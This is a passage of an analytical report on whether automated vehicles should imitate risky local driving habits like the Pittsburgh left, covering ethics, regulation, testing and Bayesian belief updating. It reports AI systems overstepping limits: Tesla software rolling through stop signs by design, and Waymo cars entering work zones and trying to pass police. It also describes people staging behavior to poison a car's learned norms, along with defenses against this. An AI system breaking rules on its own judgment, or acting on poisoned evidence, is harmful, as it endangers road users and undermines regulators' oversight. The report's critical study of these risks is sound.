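When the car turns first, its passenger saves 15 seconds, while the oncoming driver and any pedestrians share the danger without having agreed to it. Locals arguably agree to the convention by taking part in it, but that doesn't cover the 30% who don't yield, or visitors and children. A stronger objection is that all driving puts other people at risk without asking them. But people can at least expect a car to follow the published rules and plan around them, which they can't do with a rule the car has worked out from watching their neighbors.

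*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a 2020 report by 14 experts for the European Commission, sets a stricter standard than a calculation in dollars. Its first recommendation is that automated vehicles should not cause more physical harm than a suitable benchmark based on ordinary driving, and that no group of road users, such as cyclists, should be worse off. Benefits such as less congestion can't make up for an increase in harm. On this view, turning first wouldn't become acceptable if the time it saved were worth $4 instead of $0.08.

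The recommendation applies separately to every model and software update, so a company couldn't use its safer cars to offset a dangerous update. But the benchmark is conventional driving, so a very safe car could add the Pittsburgh left, become somewhat more dangerous and still be safer than the benchmark. Developers who took the principle seriously would also compare each update with the version it replaced.

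### Breaking the law

The traffic code forbids the Pittsburgh left. For some people that ends the discussion, but the European experts disagree. They write that traffic rules are "a means to road safety, not an end in themselves," and that safety may sometimes require breaking one. Their example is a car that mounts the curb to let an emergency vehicle pass. They offer three ways to handle such cases:

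- Policymakers change the rule.
- The car hands the decision to a human.
- The car breaks the rule, provided it can explain why, and the courts decide whether it was justified.

They rule out comfort and efficiency as reasons. The Pittsburgh left saves time and makes nobody safer, so it fails.

Handing the decision to a remote operator wouldn't work at a green light either. The experts accept this only if the operator has enough time and information to decide responsibly, and the chance to turn first lasts a second or two. Remote help can be slow even without such a deadline. Speedway Media's *Who Gets a Ticket When a Driverless Car Is Pulled Over?* (2026) describes Waymo cars stalling at dead traffic lights during a San Francisco blackout while they waited for remote confirmation.

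In *Ethics of automated vehicles*, Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) examine how a car could break rules to reduce risk, using speeding and mounting the sidewalk as their two cases. They argue that current traffic rules don't suit automated vehicles but that a separate set of rules for them would be inappropriate. Instead, they propose that government bodies define "ethical goal functions", which would tell the software what goals to pursue and how to weigh them. A reward function inferred from local drivers would be a poor substitute because it would reflect those drivers' impatience.

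A company policy of turning first is also different from one driver's lapse. Engineers who program a fleet to do so have planned thousands of violations in advance, so they can't blame a moment's inattention.

### What a fleet would do to the convention

A company's cars all run much the same software and may drive all day, so if they turn first, oncoming drivers will see the practice more often and come to expect it. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) puts Waymo's fleet in Los Angeles at more than 1,000 cars. That is a small part of the city's traffic and probably couldn't establish a new habit across the whole city, but it might establish one in a few neighborhoods where the cars are common.

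Entrenching the convention could in principle make it safer, because fewer turning drivers would meet someone who didn't yield. In the example above, though, more than 99% of drivers would have to yield before the expected benefit of turning first matched the expected harm. Getting there from 70% would mean years of turns that did more harm than good on average, and out-of-town drivers would still arrive without knowing the convention. A fleet that always waited might instead slowly weaken the habit.

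### Why the turn looks safe from the street

A car that learns by watching will see many successful Pittsburgh lefts. With the invented figures, 3 turns in 100,000 end in a crash, so a car that watches 1,000 of them has a 97% chance of seeing no crash. To show with 95% confidence that the crash rate was low enough for the turn to break even, it would need to watch about 3.6 million turns without seeing a crash. Fifty cars driving around the clock, each seeing four of these turns an hour, would need about two years to see that many.

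The evidence is also selective. Most of the drivers the car sees turning first have so far done it without serious consequences. If the city installs turn arrows at the intersections with the worst crashes, the habit will survive mainly where it is least dangerous. IRL doesn't correct for this. It infers that local drivers consider the turn worthwhile, which reflects their judgment of the risk rather than its actual size.

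Developers have better evidence than the car does, because they can look at police reports, insurance claims and near misses from many cities. Those records include the people who crashed, though they may not show whether a left-turner was following a local habit or misjudged a gap.

### How regulators and developers have decided

Tesla is the clearest case of a company programming its cars to follow a common but illegal habit. In October 2020, it released software that let some cars roll through all-way stops. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), filed with NHTSA, lists seven conditions for doing so. The driver had to have enabled the feature, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph. The car also had to detect no relevant moving cars near the intersection and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. Visibility had to be sufficient, and every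 road entering the intersection had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

Tesla met NHTSA to discuss the feature on January 10 and 19, 2022, and decided the next day to recall 53,822 vehicles, though it calls the decision voluntary. It planned to disable the feature with a software update starting in early February. The company said it knew of no crashes, injuries or deaths related to the feature. NHTSA (2022) described the problem in general terms, saying that failing to stop at a stop sign can increase the risk of a crash.

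The seven conditions were much more careful than most human drivers are when they roll through a stop sign, and the feature may have done no harm. Fifteen months without a known crash is weak evidence of that, because Tesla's report doesn't give the number of rolling stops and only a limited group of early users had the software at first. Even a million rolling stops without a crash would be consistent with a crash rate of up to 3 in a million. Tesla disabled the feature without anyone having to show that it had caused a crash, so in practice the company bore the burden of proof.

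A larger recall followed in February 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that it covered 362,758 Teslas, with problems that included incomplete stops, going straight from turn-only lanes and not always following speed limits. Those may have been ordinary errors, unlike the rolling stop, which was a design decision.

British reform has concentrated on who is responsible for the car's driving. In a joint report in January 2022, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission recommended new laws for automated vehicles in Great Britain. Under the proposals, described in the Law Commission's *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced*, the person in the driving seat would no longer be responsible while an authorized self-driving feature was in use. The company or body that obtained the authorization would face regulatory sanctions instead. The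 Automated Vehicles Act 2024 later enacted a scheme of this kind. For the left turn, this places the decision with the people who wrote the software, since a passenger can't meaningfully choose how the car handles each green light.

Until 2026, police in California could not cite a driverless car for a traffic violation. Speedway Media reports that an officer in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, but with no driver to cite, the police could only tell the company. Rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026 let an officer issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets July 1, 2026, as the effective date. The manufacturer must pass each notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as involving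 potential danger.

After a notice, the DMV investigates and decides what the company must fix, according to a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2026). If the company can't fix it, the DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke its permit. Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety researcher, told Speedway Media that a fine of a few hundred dollars means little to a large company, but that a record lets the DMV act on patterns. A fleet programmed to make Pittsburgh lefts would produce such a pattern.

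The California DMV can also now restrict where, when and how fast a company's cars drive, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Under the 2018 rules, it could only suspend or revoke a permit. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that three Waymo cars entered a closed work zone on Route 101 on November 5, 2026. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to hold it back. On November 11, the DMV used its new power to bar Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, and Waymo then suspended freeway rides in other states too.

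There is no sign that these cars were copying local drivers, so the case isn't an example of an adopted convention, but it does bear on how much a good overall safety record would excuse one. Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and it said that nobody was hurt on Route 101. The DMV's reason for the freeway ban was "recurring incursions" into work zones despite earlier corrections (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The regulator judged that particular behavior rather than Waymo's average safety. It would probably also reject a company's total crash rate as a defense of the Pittsburgh left.

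Drivers also pass slow vehicles every day without objection. A car could observe thousands of these passes without encountering the rare case in which the slow vehicle is a police car deliberately holding traffic back.

### Three policies

Developers could forbid their cars from ever imitating a risky convention, allow imitation only when it lowers the total risk to everyone, or allow it only with a regulator's approval. Under all three policies, the car could still accommodate other drivers who follow the convention.

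| Maneuver | Never | Only if total risk falls | Only with approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning first, uninvited | No | No | No, unless real figures are far better than the invented ones |
| Turning first after a clear wave | No | Only if waiting is riskier | Possibly |
| Matching traffic 10 km/h over the limit | No | Not on current evidence | Possibly |
| Mounting an empty curb for an ambulance | No | Yes | Yes, if approved in advance |

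The best argument for never adopting a locally risky convention is that a company looking for beneficial exceptions will mostly find false ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that developers assess 100 risky conventions, of which 5 lower total risk. Their analysis approves 90% of the good ones and wrongly approves 10% of the rest. They would adopt 4 or 5 good conventions and 9 or 10 bad ones, so about two-thirds of the adoptions would be mistakes. A flat ban avoids all of these mistakes. It is also easy to test, and it fits the requirement in California's 2018 rules that companies certify their cars as capable of obeying all the rules of the road. Its weakness is that a car would block an ambulance to stay off an empty sidewalk, which defeats the purpose of the rule it is following.

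Allowing a convention only when it lowers total risk handles the ambulance case. This test reflects the idea that the rules exist to protect people, and it applies equally to breaking a rule and following one. It is stricter than the dollar calculation because it doesn't count saved time. Turning left after a clear wave passed that calculation, but it adds a little risk, so it fails this test unless waiting is more dangerous.

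Crashes are too rare for a car, or even a small fleet, to measure the risk. A maneuver can also reduce total injuries while shifting some of the risk onto other people. If it prevents three injuries a year to people in cars and causes one to a pedestrian, pedestrians are worse off, which the European experts would not accept.

A regulator can pool evidence from several companies and refuse a maneuver that shifts danger onto pedestrians. Its approval is also the closest practical substitute for consent, because the people at risk can complain to a public body and vote for those who oversee it, but have no say in a company's software. But regulators are slow. The DMV published draft rules in August 2024 and took 20 months to adopt the final ones. No agency will hold a hearing on every small town's habits, and an agency that licenses vehicles may lack the power to approve what the traffic code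 forbids.

It would probably work best to use the second policy as the test and the third to decide who applies it. Engineers would show that a type of maneuver, such as making way for an ambulance, lowers total risk without making any group worse off. The regulator would then approve it for defined conditions before any car needed it. What a car learned from bystanders could lead engineers to propose a maneuver, but the car would not imitate a risky convention without approval, however high the posterior probability.

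The Pittsburgh left would fail at the first step, because a town that wants left-turners to go first can install a left-turn arrow. Then nobody has to guess whether the oncoming driver will wait.

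## Testing adaptation and reversing it when it goes wrong

A car that adapts to local drivers will behave differently in different towns, so its developers can't approve it by checking one fixed set of behaviors. They have to test how it learns, including what happens when it learns something false and how quickly it recovers. The left-turn numbers in this section are also invented.

### Choosing the test towns

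Developers should test on whole towns that were left out of training. If they hold out random recordings instead, a car tested on one side of Pittsburgh has already seen how people drive on the other. *CityGen* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the usual test on nuScenes, which uses scenes from Boston and Singapore for both training and testing. It instead trains only on Singapore and tests only on Boston. But with one pair of cities, developers can't tell whether errors come from unfamiliar conventions or unfamiliar road layouts, and nobody has a full list of the conventions in either city.

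In simulation, developers can plant the conventions themselves. They need at least four kinds of town:

- one where drivers let the first left-turner go
- one with no such convention
- one where the convention is harmful, with a known crash rate for turning first
- one where the convention ends partway through the test

In the harmful town, the car passes if it accommodates left-turners but never turns first uninvited, even when its estimate reaches 0.999.

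Tests in towns with no convention need the most repetition. A car that makes no false adoptions in 20 of these towns could still have a false-adoption rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 towns with no false adoptions. To move from a prior of 0.05 to a threshold of 0.95, the car needs evidence that favors the convention by a factor of 361. If its assumptions about drivers are correct, the chance of ever collecting that much misleading evidence is at most 1 in 361. Ten false adoptions in 300 towns would therefore mean that the assumptions are wrong.

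NormGym, with its planted norms, comes closest to this design. Li and colleagues also tested each model on layouts it had not seen, where Claude Opus 5's success rate was only four percentage points lower. But each norm stays fixed for the whole run, so the test can't measure how long a model takes to drop one. *LoSoNA* (2026) hides a norm in a group conversation and scores a single reply, so it can't measure how long a model takes to adopt or drop the norm.

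### What to measure

| Measure | How to count it | What the left-turn model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Time to adoption | Encounters until the estimate passes the threshold | 6.8 on average, for a threshold of 0.95 |
| False adoptions | Share of towns without the convention where the estimate passes the threshold | At most 1 in 361 |
| Harm during adaptation | Crashes, near misses and delays, compared with a car that keeps its safe default | Depends on the maneuver |
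| Time to reversal | Encounters after the convention ends until the car stops acting on it | Depends on how the model allows for change |

Many driving tests instead score how closely a car resembles local drivers, so a car that copies the Pittsburgh left scores higher than one that waits. The score can also fail to show whether a car follows the convention. If one maneuver in 200 is a left-turn encounter at the front of the line, a car could differ from local drivers in every such encounter and still match them 99.5% of the time.

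It helps to score realism and success separately, as Wang and colleagues did for NOMAD, which adapts a car using a city's map. In Singapore, the success rate rose, and the realism score rose from 0.679 to about 0.765. Some versions of the policy saved during training scored higher on realism and others on success, so developers could choose among them. Neither score measures whether the car has learned a particular convention.

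Human ratings have their own bias. *E-SocialNav* (2026), which trains a small language model to guide robots among people, found that its annotators tended to be conservative and expresses doubt that one social standard could suit every place. *SocialNav* (2025) reports compliance scores more than twice those of the next-best method in unfamiliar environments, but its examples are about keeping to sidewalks, which is expected of robots in most towns. A dataset such as *ACME* (2026), which covers several cultures and kinds of robot, would be a better source of examples of local differences, such as which side of a corridor people use.

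The car also has to follow its own plans during the test. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned their Japanese planner on three cities and tested it on Singapore, the error in its planned paths fell by 35%, but the overall score dropped from 0.858 to 0.598 when a simulated car followed those plans among vehicles that reacted to it. Another adaptation method scored well because it planned almost the same path everywhere. On average, its paths for different scenes were about 10 meters apart, down from over 100 before adaptation. Developers can catch that failure by comparing plans across scenes.

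Adaptation can improve driving. *Expand-and-Prune* (2026) changes which candidate paths a planner considers at run time, and raised a combined driving score from 76.4 to 80.5 on unfamiliar scenarios in the Fail2Drive benchmark.

Evidence from real vehicles is much thinner. Li and colleagues ran their base planner on a vehicle twice, at a site it had trained on. It completed the course on one run, and on the other it moved 72 meters at no more than 0.23 m/s and then stopped. They have not yet tested the adapted versions on a vehicle, and there appears to be no published test of a car learning a local convention on the road.

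### How long the car takes to change its mind

A town may lose the convention after years of following it. If the town has installed left-turn arrows, the car can detect them and immediately drop the convention at those lights. If drivers have stopped yielding without any change to the lights, the car has to infer this from their behavior.

After 100 typical encounters with the convention in place, the car has gained 103.3 nats of evidence. It started at −2.9, so its log odds are 100.3. Once the convention ends, a typical encounter subtracts only 0.79, so the car needs about 126 of them to return to even odds. At four encounters an hour, that takes more than 31 hours. The delay does little harm if the car only holds back for left-turners, but a car that relied on other drivers to yield would be in danger throughout.

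The car is slow because ordinary updating assumes that the town never changes. Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, derived the correct update when the answer may switch with probability H before each observation:

L_n = ψ(L_{n−1}) + LLR_n

ψ(L) = L + ln[(1 − H)/H + e^(−L)] − ln[(1 − H)/H + e^L]

L is the log odds, LLR is the log likelihood ratio of the new observation, H is the chance of a change at each encounter, and ψ is what remains of the old belief after allowing for a possible change. If H is zero, ψ(L) equals L. Otherwise ψ cannexceed ln[(1 − H)/H]. If H is 0.1%, the cap is 6.9 nats, a probability of 0.999, however long the car has watched. At 0.79 nats per encounter, it then takes about 9 contrary encounters to cancel the old belief, instead of 126.

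The drawback is more false alarms, in which the estimate falls below 50% even though the convention still exists. With the 0.1% setting, six refusals in a row are enough to cause one.

| Chance of change per encounter | Cap on belief | Contrary encounters to reach even odds | Average encounters between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 126, after 100 supporting ones | Practically unlimited |
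| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 nats | 17 | 1 to 3 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 nats | 9 | 1,000 to 2,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 nats | 6 | 100 to 200 |

Allowing for change also sets a minimum for the estimated probability of the convention, about 0.5% if the assumed chance of change is 1 in 100. A car with the 0.34% threshold from the earlier example would then always wait for left-turners, even in a town where nobody expected it to.

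Developers should set the model's assumed chance of change per year rather than per encounter. Fifty cars that share their observations together record 200 encounters an hour. At a chance of 1 in 1,000 per encounter, their model would assume that the town changes its habits every five hours on average, and it would raise a false alarm every five to ten hours. But a town's driving habits can last for decades, as the Pittsburgh left has. Habits at a single intersection can change much faster than those of a whole town, so each intersection needs its own rate.

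The rate of change can be learned from experience. Glaze and colleagues asked people to judge which of two triangles on a screen had produced each star in a series, while the source switched at a rate the participants weren't told. They adjusted to different rates, though imperfectly. Developers could use several years of recordings from the same towns to estimate how often conventions change.

### When cars learn from one another

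Suppose the cars in a fleet arrive in a town one after another, and each has one encounter of its own from which it could judge whether the town has the convention and be right 70% of the time. Each car sees how the earlier ones drive, but not what they observed. If the first two act alike, the third does best to copy them even when its own encounter suggests the opposite, because two such encounters outweigh one. The same is true for every later car.

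Economists call this an *informational cascade*, a term from *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992). With these figures, the fleet settles on the wrong answer 16% of the time, whether it has ten cars or a thousand. If 100 cars pooled their encounters and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than 0.01% of the time.

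Discounting the copies doesn't solve the problem. *Social Learning of Ranking* (2026) considers an observer who realizes that most earlier agents were only copying and ignores them. The observer still follows the two who started the cascade. What the copying cars saw never influenced their driving, so nobody can recover it by watching them. The cars should therefore share their encounters instead of their conclusions. However, Bikhchandani and colleagues use cascades to explain why mass behavior is fragile, and a few good observations should likewise be enough to overturn a fleet's belief that rests on two encounters.

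Language models may be more prone to herding than people. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had agents built on 13 models recommend unfamiliar songs one after another. When agents could see earlier recommendations, their choices moved away from those of agents that couldn't. The shift was about nine times as large as in an earlier experiment with people, or four times as large when the songs also appeared in order of popularity. The models were also less able to correct an early mistake. GPT-5 came close to the human level, and the comparison is rough because the people listened to songs while the models read lyrics. Still, the results are a reason not to let a fleet's language models read one another's guesses about a town's norms.

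A fleet can also learn a false convention from its own cars' caution, even if no car is designed to copy the others. Suppose that in a town without the convention, 10% of human drivers yield to left-turners, while every fleet car holds back for them as a precaution and other fleet cars count this as yielding. An observing car gains evidence for the convention whenever more than 36% of oncoming drivers yield. Fleet cars push the rate above that level once they make up 29% of the oncoming drivers it sees. Few cities have that high a share of fleet cars, but a street beside a depot might. Even at 10% of traffic, they would make a car take about 50% longer to reject the convention.

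Excluding automated vehicles from the evidence brings the rate back to 10%. A company knows where its own cars are, and its software can usually recognize other companies' automated cars by their sensors. This works less well if human drivers have started to copy the automated cars.

### People who react to the car or perform for it

People also learn what a robot car will do. If it always waits at a green light, left-turners will start going ahead of it, even if they don't do this with one another. The car would then record a convention that exists only around it. The best evidence of local norms comes from encounters between two human drivers, recorded by the car from a distance. Even those drivers may behave more politely near a vehicle covered in cameras. Developers can check for this by comparing the car's recordings with those from fixed traffic cameras. If 40% of drivers yield near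 the company's cars and 10% elsewhere, the cars are probably changing how people drive.

Some people may stage behavior for the car to learn, as a joke, to keep it off their street, or to damage the company. The car learns the norm after only four yields in a row, which a few friends could arrange in an afternoon. People could also stage refusals, which is more dangerous because the car might stop holding back. A model that forgets quickly is easier to fool. With a 0.1% allowance for change, a dozen refusals in a row would take the car from near certainty to below its threshold of 0.34%. With no allowance, and after 100 typical encounters, it would take 97 refusals.

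Several corrections for honest but repetitive evidence also help defend against staged evidence. The car can count each driver once and treat the behavior of drivers at the same intersection as correlated. With a correlation of 0.3, even unlimited staged yields at one intersection would raise its estimate only to 0.97. The car can also require evidence from different days and parts of town. An organized group could still meet those conditions, especially if it is patient. Hashemi and colleagues cite an experiment in which committed minorities of language-model agents shifted the conventions of a whole population.

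Limiting how the car acts on its belief gives better protection. A staged convention can do little harm if, as with safe distances, the car can become more cautious on its own but needs an engineer's approval to become less cautious, including to stop holding back. The engineer can release an approved change to a few cars first, and to the rest of the fleet only if those cars have no trouble. This delays useful changes by days or weeks, but the car has a safe default in the meantime.

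### Limiting and undoing updates

Cars that adapt their neural networks while driving need limits on those changes too. The method in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* changes about 0.11% of a network's parameters. After each proposed update, it clips each of these parameters to within a fixed distance of its recent average. It then reverts the update unless the updated planner would have predicted the car's latest position better than the old planner. Across several models, the method recovered an average of 36% of the path accuracy lost under severe shifts such as fog.

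Because the limit is centered on a moving average, it can still allow slow drift. Suppose a parameter represents how long oncoming drivers wait, and each update must stay within 0.1 seconds of an average that moves 1% of the way toward each new value. Evidence that always pushes in one direction then moves the average by 0.001 seconds per update, or a full second after 1,000 updates. Developers could add a second limit around the value they originally released. That would stop both gradual drift and people who patiently try to mislead the car, but it would also stop the car from adapting fully to a very unusual town.

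The tests used recordings, so the planner's predictions had no effect on where the car went. On the road, the car would largely follow its own plan, so the check would pass a bad plan that the car carried out exactly. The tests on city recordings also reset the parameters after every scene, so they don't show what happens over months.

Regular resets are the simplest way to remove accumulated mistakes, but they also remove everything useful the system has learned. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports a significant drop in accuracy right after each reset. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) instead wait for a warning sign before resetting an image classifier. A failing classifier tends to give the same few answers for every image, so when its answers become more concentrated than usual,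 the method resets the layers nearest the output, and more of them if the problem looks worse. On the hardest benchmark, it improved on the best earlier result by 44%. A car might need a different warning sign, since it can learn a false convention while its predictions remain varied.

Mistakes are easier to undo when a car stores what it learns in each town separately. Li and colleagues' Japanese planner has a separate add-on for each site, so engineers can restore one site's earlier version without changing the others. When the researchers updated the whole set of add-ons using only 20 new scenes, the path errors at the four original sites rose by a total of 17 to 38 meters. Mixing in old scenes kept the increase to about 0.9 meters. After any update, developers should therefore retest the car in towns where it already drove well.

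To undo a mistaken belief about a convention, engineers should reset its probability to the prior of 0.05, not to zero, and return the car to its safe default. They should also find out which evidence caused the mistake, or the car may repeat it within a few encounters.

### What to log

An investigator who asks why a car adopted a convention needs more than its final estimate. The log should contain:

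- the prior and the data it came from
- each encounter's time, place and sensor record, and whether the other vehicle was automated
- the likelihood ratio the car assigned, and its estimate before and after
- rival explanations and their probabilities
- observations the car excluded, with the reason
- the adoption threshold, the software version and the name of anyone who approved the change

The investigator can use these records to repeat the calculation without suspect evidence. Suppose a car adopted the left-turn convention after seven yields and two refusals, at a probability of 0.9998. According to the log, four of the yields came from the company's own cars. Without them, the probability is 0.67, so the car should not have adopted the convention.

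NormGym keeps a simpler record, in which the model writes down its current belief and confidence after every step. Li and colleagues used this record to trace GPT-5.6 Sol's false hypothesis about keeping its distance. However, the written belief may not be what caused the model's behavior, and nobody can recalculate it with one observation removed.

Detailed logs also record where bystanders were and how they drove. For most encounters, the company could delete the video after a short period and keep only the figures. It should keep the video for any encounter that helped a convention pass its threshold, because an investigator may need to check whether the driver was yielding or had stopped for a child at the curb.
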